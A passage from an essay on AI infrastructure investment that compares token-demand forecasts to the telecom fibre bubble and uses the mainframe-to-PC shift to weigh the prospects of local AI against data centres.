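Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year is close to WorldCom's false figure, and it also depends on what companies report about their own traffic. The estimate could still be right, and AI companies' rising revenue is evidence that much of the growth is real. But a builder who plans from token counts rather than the computing they require could make a similar mistake.

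Fibre had one advantage over servers, which is that it could wait. The glass was still good when demand arrived years later.

### Mainframes and personal computers

Supporters of local AI have their own precedent in the shift from mainframes to personal computers. The venture capitalist Tunguz titled his article *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people shared one mainframe, a large and expensive computer, for much the same reason that customers share an AI server today. Personal computers, which went on general sale from 1977, were far less powerful, but their owners didn't have to wait or pay for time on them.

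Much of what people did with personal computers was new. Few managers would have paid for mainframe time to try a dozen versions of a budget, but with a spreadsheet on the desk it cost nothing. IBM, the leading mainframe maker, also sold personal computers but still lost $8.1 billion in 1993. An incumbent can suffer badly from a shift to small machines even when it sells them.

Central computing then came back. Personal computers became more useful when people connected them, and websites, email and online shops all needed servers. Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006, and today's hyperscalers grew from businesses like that. Phones and laptops now do more computing than mainframes ever did, and they send far more work to data centres.

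However, nearly 30 years passed between the first popular personal computers and Amazon's cloud service, and the companies that gained most from the return to centralised computing were not those that had lost the mainframe business. A recovery like that would not help someone who had bought servers with a five-year life.

The move to local AI could also be less complete than the move to personal computers. Someone with a personal computer in 1985 usually had no fast connection to a bigger one, so they could only do jobs that their own machine could handle. A laptop today can run a small model for one step and call a data centre for the next. The memory shortage will also slow the move. But most people already own a computer or a phone, whereas almost nobody owned a computer in 1977, so once small models need less memory, they could spread much faster than personal computers did.
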